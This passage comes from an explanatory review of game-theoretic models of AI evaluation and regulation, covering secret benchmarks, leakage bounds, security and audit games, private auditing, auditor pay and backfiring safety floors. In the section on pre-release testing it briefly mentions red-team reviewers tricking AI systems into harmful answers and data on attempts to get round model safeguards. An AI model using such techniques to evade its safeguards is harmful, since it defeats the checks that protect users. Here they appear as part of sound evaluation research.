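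Suppose the evaluator draws n tasks in each of T rounds and there are N tasks in all. If the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match social relevance, then after T rounds the weight it gives to what it has seen is

nT / (nT + N)

With N = 400 and n = 4, this weight is 9 percent after 10 rounds and 50 percent after 100. Truong and colleagues' leakage theorem limits the loss to 4 times this weight, again for scores from 0 to 1.

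The paper's constants are inconsistent. In early rounds, when nT is small, the theorem gives a bound of about 4nT/N, but the accompanying text gives 2nT/N, which matches the tighter factor of 2. A later theorem omits the factor. In the example, the bound with the factor of 4 exceeds the largest possible loss after 34 rounds, while the bound with the factor of 2 remains informative for about 100 rounds.

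The theorem and its proof give the developer different starting beliefs, and this discrepancy has larger consequences. The starting belief counts for as much as one observed task in the theorem, but as much as N tasks, here 400, in the proof. After the first round of four tasks, the developer would give 80 percent of the weight to what it had seen under the theorem's version, but 1 percent under the proof's. The slow leakage therefore requires a developer that holds to its starting belief as firmly as if it had already seen 400 tasks. The paper carries the imprint of NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference that runs from 6 to 13 December, so the published version may still correct these points.

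### Correcting the set of tasks

The evaluator can limit the effect of leakage by changing what it tests. In the model, it finds a gap in its coverage each round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a fraction c of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. It could find gaps through incident reports, coverage reviews or comparisons of how models rank on different parts of the test. Truong and colleagues show that user complaints would also make larger gaps more likely to be found if users encounter all tasks equally often and complain more about worse failures.

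As the test changes, the developer's older observations become less useful, so its knowledge levels off at the equivalent of n/c tasks, where n is the number of tasks per round. With N = 400, n = 4 and c = 0.1, that is 40 tasks, and the weight the developer gives to past tests stays at 9 percent however long the game lasts. With n = 32, the limit rises to 320 tasks and the weight to 44 percent.

Truong and colleagues conclude that correction can restore the original alignment in the long run, but their proof leaves an error that does not disappear with time. According to the main text, this error vanishes if the evaluator corrects slowly enough, but in the proof it does not depend on the speed of correction. It vanishes when each correction covers a very broad range of tasks, but only if all tasks are equally relevant. In the run that illustrates the theorem, the error is about 0.4, while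 the evaluator's total payoff in single-round runs is roughly 0.25 to 0.55 on the same scale.

Correcting tests quickly also takes a lot of work. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) notes that one recent benchmark needed more than 1,000 experts from 50 countries.

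To choose the number of tasks per round, Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the long-run bound on leakage:

V/n + n/(cN + n)

Here V is the variance of the model's results across tasks. The first term falls as n rises, and the second term rises. If cN is greater than V, the sum is lowest at

n = cN√V / (√(cN) − √V)

The optimal number of tasks rises with noise and, in the range where correction is fast, with the speed of correction. If cN is less than V, the formula is optimized by drawing as many tasks as possible. Adding a variance to a loss assumes that one unit of each is equally bad, which an evaluator might not accept.

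### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. From the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions, they estimated eight latent skills and how much each question depends on each skill. The simulated evaluator knows four of the skills, and 90 of the 400 tasks in the simulation's pool require only those four. The simulated developer divides a fixed capacity among all eight skills, so improving one leaves less capacity for the others.

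In a single round, publishing the tasks keeps the evaluator well below the best outcome, however many it publishes. If the test is secret, a developer that knows all eight skills and has sampled enough tasks comes close to the best outcome. (One caption in the appendix has the result getting worse as the developer knows more, which contradicts the main text.)

Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grows steadily, and it grows faster when the evaluator draws more tasks. With correction, it rises at first and then falls. The total loss ranges from below 0.1 to nearly 8, depending on the number of tasks and the speed of correction. It is highest when the evaluator draws many tasks and corrects slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

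The formula for the number of tasks does less well. With c = 0.01 it gives 9.66 tasks per round, but 3 works best in the simulation. With c = 0.1 it gives 11.52, but 34 works best. Truong and colleagues consider the formula usable because the total cost is nearly flat over a wide range at the faster rate. They also set the variance V to 2, although results between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. With V = 0.25, the formula would give about one task at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

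The simulation cannot show how real developers would respond to a secret test. The 48 systems supplied data on which questions' results are correlated, but no company changed its training in response to the evaluator. The simulated developer updates its beliefs and divides its capacity as the theory assumes, so the results mainly check the theory's internal logic. A multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning also provides little evidence about whether improving safety in one area reduces it in another.

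### Objections to secrecy

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on its exact items. The organisers of a session at the machine learning conference ICLR argue that contamination is impossible by design if a model has never seen the benchmark. But *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training tasks may closely resemble the hidden ones, so a high score may still not carry over to real use.

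Secret tests also make it harder to hold the regulator to account. A developer that fails cannot check whether the items were faulty, and outsiders cannot check whether the regulator treated every company alike. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. Esposito and Zhang suggest publishing the procedures and keeping the live items secret. A regulator could go further and publish a cryptographic hash of the items before the test. This short code would no longer match if anyone altered the items, so when the regulator later releases them, everyone can confirm that it did not change them after seeing whose system it was testing. This would make the private draw more credible as a commitment, though releasing the items gives developers information for the next round.

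As an alternative to keeping the test private, Ishida and colleagues design the benchmark so that a score above a set cap suggests leakage or gaming. For example, a test could have 100 questions with two equally correct answers each, and the regulator could choose at random which of the two to accept. A system that had not seen the answer key would score about 50 at best, and one that scored 80 would almost certainly have seen it. This method would detect training on the answers, but it would not stop a developer from neglecting areas that the test leaves out. It is also hard to apply to a test of dangerous requests, where the only correct answer is to refuse.

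Secrecy can also make a regulator's own decisions worse. Shao and colleagues study a decision-maker that adjusts its rule over time and hides the current version from applicants, who respond to an average of past rules instead. When the decision-maker corrects its rule, applicants keep responding to the old versions for a while. In the worst case, this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes. The multiplier may be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight applicants give to each past rule relative to the one after it, so γ = 0.9 gives a multiplier of 10. It may instead be the number of different starting profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one.

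This result applies when the rule itself is hidden, not when the rule is public and only the draw is private. It also covers only decision-makers that do not randomise, and assumes that some fixed rule would make no mistakes. A regulator that already knew such a rule and stuck to it would do equally well whether or not the rule was secret. Shao and colleagues also mention earlier work on partial disclosure, in which the decision-maker releases several possible rules, including the real one, much like the shortlist of areas.

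Hidden items may also measure something other than what the test is meant to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which shares three authors with *Strategic Evaluation*, simulates a market of competing AI providers. When all 13 benchmarks switched from public to private items, the gap between score and user satisfaction narrowed on ten and widened on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning that depends mainly on medical knowledge. Its private items gave more weight to general reasoning, where the providers were stronger, so scores rose although users were no better served. When private items had the same weights as the public ones, this consistent pattern disappeared.

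The simulation also raises doubt about the main argument for secrecy. According to Truong and colleagues, a private test helps because developers change what they work on. In the simulated market, where providers followed fixed rules, 93 to 96 percent of the change in the gap came from the new scoring, and providers' abilities on most benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers offer these results as hypotheses and did not test providers that deliberately target the hidden weights.

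A secret test broadens a developer's effort only if the developer believes the regulator may know more areas than it actually does. In the example with ten areas, a cost of 2 and a reward of 10, suppose the regulator knows only three areas, but the developer is unsure whether the regulator knows three or ten. Covering one of the other seven areas earns the developer 3 on average if the regulator knows all ten, and nothing otherwise. Since covering an area costs 2, the developer does so only if it thinks the probability that the regulator knows all ten is above two thirds.

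The developer may stop believing this after the first test. If it starts out 90 percent sure that the regulator knows all ten areas, and the regulator then tests the three areas that everybody knows about, its confidence drops to 7 percent. A random draw of three areas from all ten would produce exactly those three only once in 120 times. If the regulator instead tested one of those three areas per round, the developer's confidence would be 73 percent after the first round and 45 percent after the second.

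## Audits and penalties with limited inspection capacity

The random draws described so far treated every hazard area alike, but a developer may save far more by neglecting one area than another. A regulator with few evaluators has to decide how often to send them to each area. Computer scientists model this choice as a Stackelberg security game, which extends the inspection game from one target to many. Airport police and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols.

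*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) gives a standard definition of a security game. A defender has a limited number of resources, such as patrols, to cover a set of targets. For each target, each side has one payoff if the attacker strikes while the target is covered and another if it is uncovered. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender commits to a coverage probability for every target, and the attacker observes these probabilities and strikes the target that maximizes its own expected payoff.

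In AI evaluation, the regulator is the defender, its review teams are the resources and the hazard areas are the targets. A developer attacks an area by choosing to neglect safety work there.

### One review team and two hazard areas

Suppose a regulator has one review team and two hazard areas, A and B. The table shows what a developer gains by neglecting each area.

| | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
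|---|---|---|
| Area A | 3 | −1 |
| Area B | 1 | −1 |

If the team reviews A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the developer's expected gain is 3 − 4p from neglecting A and 1 − 2(1 − p) from neglecting B. With equal coverage, the developer neglects A, because that yields 1 while neglecting B yields 0. The regulator should move coverage towards A until the two gains are equal, at p = 2/3. The developer then gains 1/3 from neglecting either area. If the team reviewed A every time, the developer could neglect B without risk and gain 1.

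To deter neglect completely, the regulator has to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/2. That takes 1.25 teams, so a regulator with one team can limit the developer's gain but cannot eliminate it.

The best split does not depend on how much harm each kind of neglect does. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best coverage keeps the attacker's highest gain as low as possible, provided that a resource able to cover several targets can also cover just some of them. In the example, 2/3 and 1/3 is best whether the regulator's loss from undetected neglect of A is 10 or 1,000. Covering A more would leave B covered less, and the developer would neglect B instead. The regulator does need to know the developer's gains. If neglecting A without being reviewed is actually worth 5 to the developer, neglecting A at p = 2/3 gains it 1 on average, three times what the regulator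 expected.

Under the same condition, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. A regulator can therefore use the same review probabilities even if it is unsure whether developers can find them out.

These results assume that the attacker strikes one target at a time, but a developer can neglect both areas at once. It will neglect every area where it expects to gain, which means both areas when the inspection probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Suppose the regulator loses 10 from undetected neglect of A, 4 from undetected neglect of B, and nothing from detected neglect. Its expected loss at those probabilities is 6. The regulator can reduce this loss to 3 by inspecting A with probability 3/4, which is just enough to deter neglect there, and B with probability 1/4, although the developer still neglects B. If the loss from undetected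 neglect of B were 20 instead, the regulator should deter neglect of B and leave neglect of A undeterred, so the best allocation now depends on the harm in each area.

Commitment also matters more. A regulator that expected the developer to neglect only B would want to inspect B every time, and the developer would then go back to neglecting A. Korzhyk and colleagues ran experiments with attackers who can strike several targets at once and found many games in which the best commitment is not a Nash strategy.

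### Fines and specialised reviewers

A regulator short of reviewers can also raise the penalty for neglect. If it adds a fine f whenever a review finds neglect, the coverage needed for full deterrence falls to 3/(4 + f) in area A and 1/(2 + f) in area B. With a fine of about 0.73, one team is enough. In the table, each team lowers the regulator's payoff by 2, and each unit of the fine lowers it by 0.5, for example because of legal disputes and because developers become less open with reviewers.

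| Fine | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Teams needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 3.85 |

If large fines had no downside for the regulator, the cheapest policy would be an enormous fine and almost no reviews. The economist Gary Becker analysed this trade-off between detection and punishment in 1968. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds the trade-off to the security game. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The threat of heavy fines makes the workplace worse and lowers productivity, so a high level of punishment harms the hospital whether or not it catches anyone. A regulator of AI companies faces other limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and even a careful developer has reason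 to fear large fines if reviewers sometimes find neglect where there is none.

The best policy is harder to compute when the regulator chooses the fine as well as the probability of a review, because the developer's expected penalty is the product of the two and the problem is no longer linear. The regulator's payoff may rise and fall several times as the fine increases, so it cannot reliably find the best fine by trying values and narrowing the range. Blocki and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best policy. They also argue that an audit should work even when the audited party knows how it operates, just as good encryption works even when everyone knows the algorithm.

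Capacity also depends on which areas each reviewer can cover. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), each resource can audit at most one target, and some resources cannot audit certain targets. If the regulator in the example hired two teams of fraud specialists who could review only area B, it would have more than the 1.25 teams it would need if any team could review any area, but the developer would still gain 3 by neglecting A.

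### A proposal for testing AI systems before release

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games for three stages: checking training data for sabotage, evaluating an AI system before release, and choosing which model to use for which task. The evaluation game is closest to the two-area example. The defender is an auditing organisation, and the targets are fields of use such as coding, medicine and law. Its reviewers may be human experts, weaker AI models or teams of AI agents, each with different strengths and costs. Failures may be frequent but mild in coding, and rarer but more harmful in medicine. The game's solution determines how much reviewing each field gets, and the reviewers then use ordinary methods, such as trying to trick the system into giving harmful answers.

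Kim and colleagues name several difficulties:

- *Rare disasters.* The payoffs should reflect the worst outcomes as well as the average. A failure that does harm of 10 every time and one that does harm of 10,000 once in a thousand times have the same average, but a regulator may fear the second far more.
- *Mixed reviewers.* Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to represent them all as resources in one game.
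- *Combined tasks.* Many tasks consist of several steps or use outside tools, so a weakness may lie in the combination rather than in any one target.
- *Unknown attackers.* The defender has to learn what attackers want from limited data, such as records of past attempts to get round a model's safeguards, while attackers and models keep changing.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no results on AI systems. Its part on evaluation leaves open whether the adversary represents someone who exploits lightly monitored fields or uncertainty about where failures will occur. The two interpretations call for different policies. Reviews must be unpredictable if a developer reacts to coverage, but leaving a field unreviewed does not make accidental failures there more likely. If accidental failures were equally likely in areas A and B and did more harm in A, a single team would do best to review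 A every time. The security-game policy would assign the team to B a third of the time for deterrence, which serves no purpose when failures are accidental.

### Audits that protect privacy

A duty to protect personal data can also make coverage unequal. An audit for discrimination, for instance, may need records about real people. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to published statistics that they reveal very little about whether any one person's record is in the data. The auditor has a limited privacy budget, and each statistic uses part of it. Using more of the budget on one group's figure makes that figure more accurate but leaves less for the other groups, whose figures will be noisier.

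*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows how the auditor has divided this budget. As the leader, the auditor also announces how it will divide its capacity to follow up on the results. Each statistic has a visibility score v between 0 and 1, which the paper calls observability, equal to its share of follow-up multiplied by the informativeness of its noisy figure. The developer can see from the published plan where v is lowest, and so where remaining harm will attract the least attention.

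The game has two levels. Let h be the harm that remains in a category after the developer's safety work, and w the weight that society gives it. The developer chooses its effort in each category to minimise

sum of v × h, plus the cost of the effort

while the auditor, foreseeing this, chooses its plan to minimise

sum of w × (1 − v) × h

Burnat and Davidson call the auditor's sum the welfare-weighted observability gap. They stress that it is not the harm the audit is expected to miss, because v is a score, not a probability of detection.

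They prove that the developer's response makes the gap worse in one symmetric case, where two statistics have the same initial harm, the developer spends its whole safety budget, and the less visible statistic counts for at least as much in the gap once its lower visibility is included. Suppose initial harm is 10 in each of two groups, effort m reduces it to 10e^(−m) at a cost of m²/2, and the developer can spend 1 in total. The groups have equal weight and visibility scores of 0.5 and 0.2. An even split puts an effort of 1 into each group and leaves harm of 3.68 in both. The developer instead puts 1.20 into the more visible group and 0.75 into the other, which leaves harm of 3.02 and 4.72. Total harm rises from 7.36 to 7.74, because extra effort achieves less in the group that already gets more, and the gap rises from 4.78 to 5.29.

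The same shift in effort can help in other cases. If the more visible group in the example had three times the weight of the other, the shift would lower the gap from 8.46 to 8.30. The auditor may therefore want to make the most important categories the most visible and accept more harm in the others.

Burnat and Davidson give a counterexample to the rule that an auditor should divide its resources in proportion to the initial harm in each category. Two categories have equal harm and equal weight, so the rule gives each half of the privacy budget. One is easier to measure, and its figure is already fairly accurate, so moving some of its budget to the other category gains more accuracy than it loses and shrinks the gap. But if the auditor leaves its follow-up capacity evenly divided, even the best reallocation lowers the gap by only about half a percent.

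The gap can fall by much more than the harm does. In another example, three categories start with equal harm, and the first has three times the weight of each of the others. When the auditor moves most of its resources to the first category, the gap falls by 17 percent, from 3.31 to 2.74, but the weighted harm falls by only 5 percent, from 4.19 to 3.97. If the developer had not changed its effort, the gap would have fallen slightly further, to 2.73. The entire improvement in the gap comes from the auditor looking harder at the category with the most weight, because visible harm adds less to the gap than hidden harm does.

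Burnat and Davidson also propose an algorithm that starts from one plan, works out how the developer would respond to small changes, and adjusts the plan step by step. It may stop at a plan that is better only than similar plans, so they run it from several starting points. In their synthetic tests, it reduced the gap by 5 to 14 percent compared with equal shares when all categories had the same weight, and by 20 to 44 percent when the weights differed. Dividing resources in proportion to the weights achieves part of that gain without any model of the developer. The algorithm's gap was 13 to 20 percent lower than under this rule, which better measures the benefit of anticipating the developer's response. With the smallest privacy budget they tried, all the plans performed about equally well.

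The developers in these tests were simulated, and the results assume that they respond exactly as the theory predicts. The auditor must also know their costs and how well their safety work reduces harm. Differential privacy is used for official statistics such as the US census, but Burnat and Davidson do not claim that anyone yet uses it to audit AI systems for harm. Their model also assumes that a figure is equally informative however much harm remains, although large harms are easier to detect through noise. In their tests, the remaining harm was often far from the level at which they had fixed informativeness, so they call the assumption a modelling choice and not a close approximation.

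Their game also has only one round. When a company reports repeatedly, *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* adds that audits need both enough coverage over time and enough evidence in each report.

### Paying the auditors

In the games described so far, the leader's reviewers do their job whenever it sends them. A government that relies on private auditors also has to give them a reason to look carefully. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies a game with three kinds of player, in which the government, as regulator, sets the auditors' pay. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see the quality of their auditor before they choose whether to develop safely. The auditor is therefore a follower of the government and a leader towards the companies.

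A high-quality audit costs the auditor 1 unit more than a low-quality one. In the main version of the model, a high-quality audit catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a low-quality audit never does. The government cannot tell the two apart in advance. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, which seems efficient because it pays only for results. Bova and colleagues call this an adversarial incentive and compare it with a "vigilant" incentive, a payment that every auditor receives but loses if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

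Suppose a company develops safely only if its auditor is good, and the bounty or payment is 1.2. The auditor's profit is then:

| | Good audit, company is safe | Poor audit, company is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching violations | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor deters the violations it would have been paid to find. It has paid 1 for better tests and earns nothing, so it is better off not investing. The companies then return to unsafe development. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor would still have no violations to find. Under the vigilant incentive, the auditor earns its payment for deterring violations, so any payment above 1 makes good audits worthwhile.

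The bounty's failure depends on companies being able to observe their auditor's quality. If they could not, some might take the risk, and a large enough bounty could then pay for good audits. The bounty of 1.2 would still be too small, since even an auditor that faced only unsafe companies would spend 1 to earn an average of 0.72.

Bova and colleagues use an evolutionary model in which 50 auditors and 50 companies usually copy more successful peers, and very occasionally try something new, instead of calculating their best responses. The results are the long-run frequencies of each combination of behaviour. Auditors settle on poor audits under bounties, as the table suggests. Vigilant incentives make good audits much more common but not universal. Once companies are safe whoever audits them, auditors can become complacent and let unsafe behaviour return.

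Combining the two incentives weakens the result. Vigilant incentives still worked when 10 percent of the money went into bounties, but not when 20 percent did. The figures in the table suggest this is because a good auditor of a safe company receives only the vigilant part, which is 1.08 with 10 percent in bounties but 0.96 with 20 percent, too little to cover the cost of 1. A larger total payment might therefore fix the problem. Bova and colleagues also warn that a government can create a bounty unintentionally, for instance by awarding auditors their next contract based on the violations they have reported. Auditors paid this way would also have a reason to exaggerate what they find.

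Companies in the model gain speed by skipping safety work, and in some cases Bova and colleagues consider the risk low enough for society to prefer the faster development. In those cases, vigilant incentives have an advantage over direct government inspection. If even good audits do not make companies safe, auditors often lose their payment and stop investing, so they interfere less where the model counts interference as harmful. A government inspector with the same detection rate never stops, so it deters more unsafe behaviour but also slows companies down when the risk is low. The advantage of vigilant incentives shrinks as the harm to people outside the industry grows. Bova and colleagues accept that when such harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and fines for negligent auditors become easier to justify.

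Vigilant incentives are also less effective in a market with few AI companies. With 10 companies instead of 50, behaviour in the model becomes more erratic and good audits become rarer where they are most needed. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference, although the model leaves out competition between them.

The proposal also depends on the government discovering the violations that auditors miss, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only a share q of them, a poor auditor would keep its payment the rest of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 1/q to make good audits worthwhile. That threshold is 2 if the government finds half of the missed violations and 10 if it finds a tenth. A government that hires private auditors because it has few inspectors probably finds closer to a tenth.

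## Safety rules for several developers at once

When a rule applies to several developers, each developer's best choice can depend on what the others do. The regulator then has to predict a Nash equilibrium among them, and the same rule may have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose two developers can each do safety work that costs 3, and the regulator fines a developer 5 if its system is less safe than its rival's. If both do the work, neither pays a fine, and a developer that stopped would save 3 but pay 5. If neither does the work, neither pays a fine, and a developer that started would spend 3 without avoiding one. The rule can therefore lead to two safe systems or to none, and both developers earn more if neither does the work. Comparing each system with a fixed standard avoids this problem, because each developer then avoids a fine of 5 by spending 3, whatever its rival does.

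### A generalist and a specialist

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. One builds a general-purpose model, and another adapts it, for instance to summarise doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari call these companies the generalist and the specialist. Their game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
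2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the final product.
3. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adds to it and sells the product, or gives up, in which case neither company earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Let s₁ be the generalist's safety effort and s₂ the specialist's. The product's final safety is s₁ + s₂, and each unit of it brings in revenue of 1. The companies' costs are s₁² and s₂². With an equal split, their profits are

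generalist: (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₁²

specialist: (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₂²

Without regulation, each company earns 0.5 from another unit of its own effort, so it stops at an effort of 0.25, beyond which another unit would cost more than 0.5. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.4. The two companies already exceed this, but the rule lowers final safety from 0.5 to 0.4. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 itself, and it will, because it earns 0.2 in revenue and spends 0.16. The generalist then earns 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops its safety work. The specialist raises its effort by 0.15, while the generalist cuts its own by 0.25.

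Laufer and his co-authors call this backfiring. With an equal split, the generalist gains by stopping whenever half the floor is more than 0.1875, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, but a floor just above 0.375 cuts final safety by a quarter. The table compares other rules in the same example.

| Floor | Generalist's effort | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
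|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, one of the three researchers compares the effect to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. The essay also stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

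### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that in games with quadratic costs, for any fixed split, equal or not, that gives both companies part of the revenue, some floor for the specialist backfires. The range of such floors is wider when the generalist has a larger share. In the example, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the generalist gets a fifth of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if the generalist gets four fifths.

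The companies could also choose the split after seeing the rule. In a worked case with a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises their joint profit gives the generalist about 88 percent of the revenue. Each company puts in an effort of 0.245, final safety is 0.49, and the specialist earns nothing. By the same formulas, however, bargaining narrows the range of floors that backfire to between about 0.44 and 0.5. A floor of 0.4 no longer backfires, because the companies do better with a split that gives the generalist slightly less than 40 percent. With so small a share, the generalist gains too little from the specialist's work to justify stopping its own.

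Adding a floor for the generalist may not help if that floor is too low. In the example with an equal split and a floor of 0.4 for the specialist, a generalist with a floor of 0.1 would cut its effort to 0.1 and earn 0.19, so final safety would still fall to 0.4. With a floor of 0.12, the generalist would earn less by cutting its effort to the minimum than the 0.1875 it earns at 0.25, so it would stay at 0.25. A floor for the generalist alone never backfires, according to the June 2025 version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

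That version also lets both companies invest in performance, such as how well the product summarises notes. It proves that backfiring still occurs as long as neither safety work nor performance work raises the cost of the other too much. The theorem as stated places the floor just below the safety level that the generalist would reach by itself without regulation, which is 0.25 in the example. A floor there has no effect, because the specialist would add another 0.25 anyway. For regulation to backfire, the floor has to be just below the final level of 0.5.

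In the March 2025 version's simulations of the two-attribute game, a generalist with no safety floor invests only in performance and leaves the specialist to reach the required level of safety. Another example in that version has one generalist and three specialists, and each specialist has a floor of 1.2. Final safety falls in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the generalist prevents this.

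The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid only for performance, neither company would do safety work without a rule, so no rule could make the product less safe. The game also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the generalist leaves out and never makes the AI model less safe. In practice, a specialist may be unable to find the weaknesses it has inherited, and Laufer and colleagues note that adapting an AI model to improve its performance can weaken its safeguards. Both problems are reasons to want the generalist to do more safety work, but the game does not include them.

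### When both companies gain from regulation

In the last row of the table, final safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. This is possible because a company that adds a unit of safety pays the full cost but receives only half of the revenue. Both would earn more if each put in an effort of 0.5. But if they merely agreed to do so, the specialist would go back to 0.25 once the generalist had finished its work. The generalist would foresee this and have no reason to keep its side of the agreement.

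Floors for both companies make the agreement binding. Laufer and colleagues therefore call regulation a commitment device and suggest this could be one reason companies ask for it. They prove that under any fixed split that gives both companies a share, floors slightly above the companies' unregulated levels raise both profits. When the model also includes performance, the proof does not cover cases where safety work and performance work greatly reduce each other's costs.

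According to the abstract, suitable floors for both companies bring greater safety than a floor for one. In the example, however, a floor of 1 for the specialist alone also produces a final safety of 1. The generalist has to contribute 0.29, because otherwise the specialist would lose money and give up. The two policies differ in profits. Under the single floor, the specialist makes no profit and stays only if it is willing to break even. So part of the argument for regulating both companies is that it keeps specialists in business.

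Laufer and colleagues do not work out which floors a regulator should choose. To avoid a weak floor, the regulator has to know how safe products would be without any rule, which is hard to observe once it has announced a rule. They also leave open how competition between several generalists, or several specialists in the same field, would change the results. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a working paper on developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, in which the best policy may combine limiting the number of competitors with supporting those that remain.

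### If the specialist can game the floor

The regulator in this model observes safety perfectly, so neither company games a score. Rules that backfire do so because one company leaves work to another. Without gaming, a floor above the unregulated safety level cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market has to meet it.

Gaming removes this protection. Suppose the regulator sees only a score, which the specialist can raise through safety work or gaming. A unit of gaming adds as much to the score as a unit of safety and has the same cost function, but customers still pay only for real safety. The companies split the revenue equally, and the regulator sets a floor of 0.6 for the specialist.

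The specialist now chooses the cheapest mix of real safety and gaming to fill any gap the generalist leaves. The generalist does best by halving its effort to 0.125. The specialist adds 0.3625 of safety and 0.1125 of gaming, so the product scores 0.6. Its real safety is about 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it would have without a rule. In this version, every floor between 0.44 and 0.625 backfires, including some well above the unregulated level.

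### An auction for safer systems

A minimum safety threshold gives developers no reason to exceed it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose making developers compete for an extra reward. The regulator sets the threshold, bars any system that falls short, and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair get a licence, and the one with the more compliant system also earns a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval of its next product.

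This is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. A developer bids by spending money to make its system compliant, and it cannot get that money back if a rival does better. Each developer knows what a licence and the premium are worth to it, but knows only how these values are distributed among its rivals.

A simple case shows how the equilibrium works. Suppose a licence is worth $60 million to every developer, reaching the threshold costs $40 million, and the premium is worth between 0 and $20 million, with every value equally likely. With no premium, every developer would spend exactly 40. With a premium, a developer that values it at v million spends

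40 + v²/40

If every developer follows this formula, those that value the premium more spend more, so a developer that values it at v outspends a share v/20 of its rivals. Outspending another twentieth of them would be worth v/20 to the developer but would require spending about v/20 more, so it gains nothing by changing its spending. A developer that values the premium at 10 spends 42.5, and one that values it at 20 spends 50. Average spending is about 43.3, so the premium raises spending by 8 percent.

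The premium can also bring in developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that valued a licence at only 38 would not pay 40 for the licence alone. But if it also valued the premium at 20, it could join, spend 50, win both and make a profit of 8.

In Bornstein and colleagues' own model, the value of a licence also varies between developers, and the premium is worth no more than the licence. They derive equilibria in which developers submit systems that exceed the threshold. They report that in simulations the auction raised compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with rules that only set a minimum. No regulator has yet tested the auction on real developers.

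Bornstein and colleagues say the premium should go to the better half of the systems above the threshold, since a regulator could not afford to reward them all. Random pairing does not always select that half. With four developers, one draw in three pairs the best system with the second-best and the third-best with the worst, so the second-best gets nothing and the third-best wins.

### When developers can game the auction

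Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator tests each system on the same kind of data as its developer does, and that a more compliant system always costs more. They support the cost assumption with research showing that larger models, and models that use more computing time per answer, often resist attacks better. In their main model, a developer cannot raise its score without making its system safer.

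Suppose instead that $1 million buys either one point of real safety or two points through gaming. Developers then put all their money into gaming. In the example, a score of 40 now costs $20 million instead of $40 million, and competition for the premium still adds an average of $3.3 million per developer. None of this spending makes anyone safer, whereas when developers compete through real safety, even the loser's spending benefits the public, because its system is also released and is safer than the rule required.

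The outcome may be little better if only some developers can game the metric. A developer that games it can reach a score of 50 for $25 million, half of what an honest rival would spend. If an honest developer faced mostly rivals that game the metric, it would rarely win the premium and would have little reason to exceed the threshold. The regulator would then pay the premium mainly to developers that are good at gaming.

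### More than one regulator

The leaders can also conflict. In Yaghini and colleagues' game, the fairness and privacy regulators may disagree about what the developer should do. For example, protecting people's data often means adding noise during training, which can make a system less accurate for small groups.

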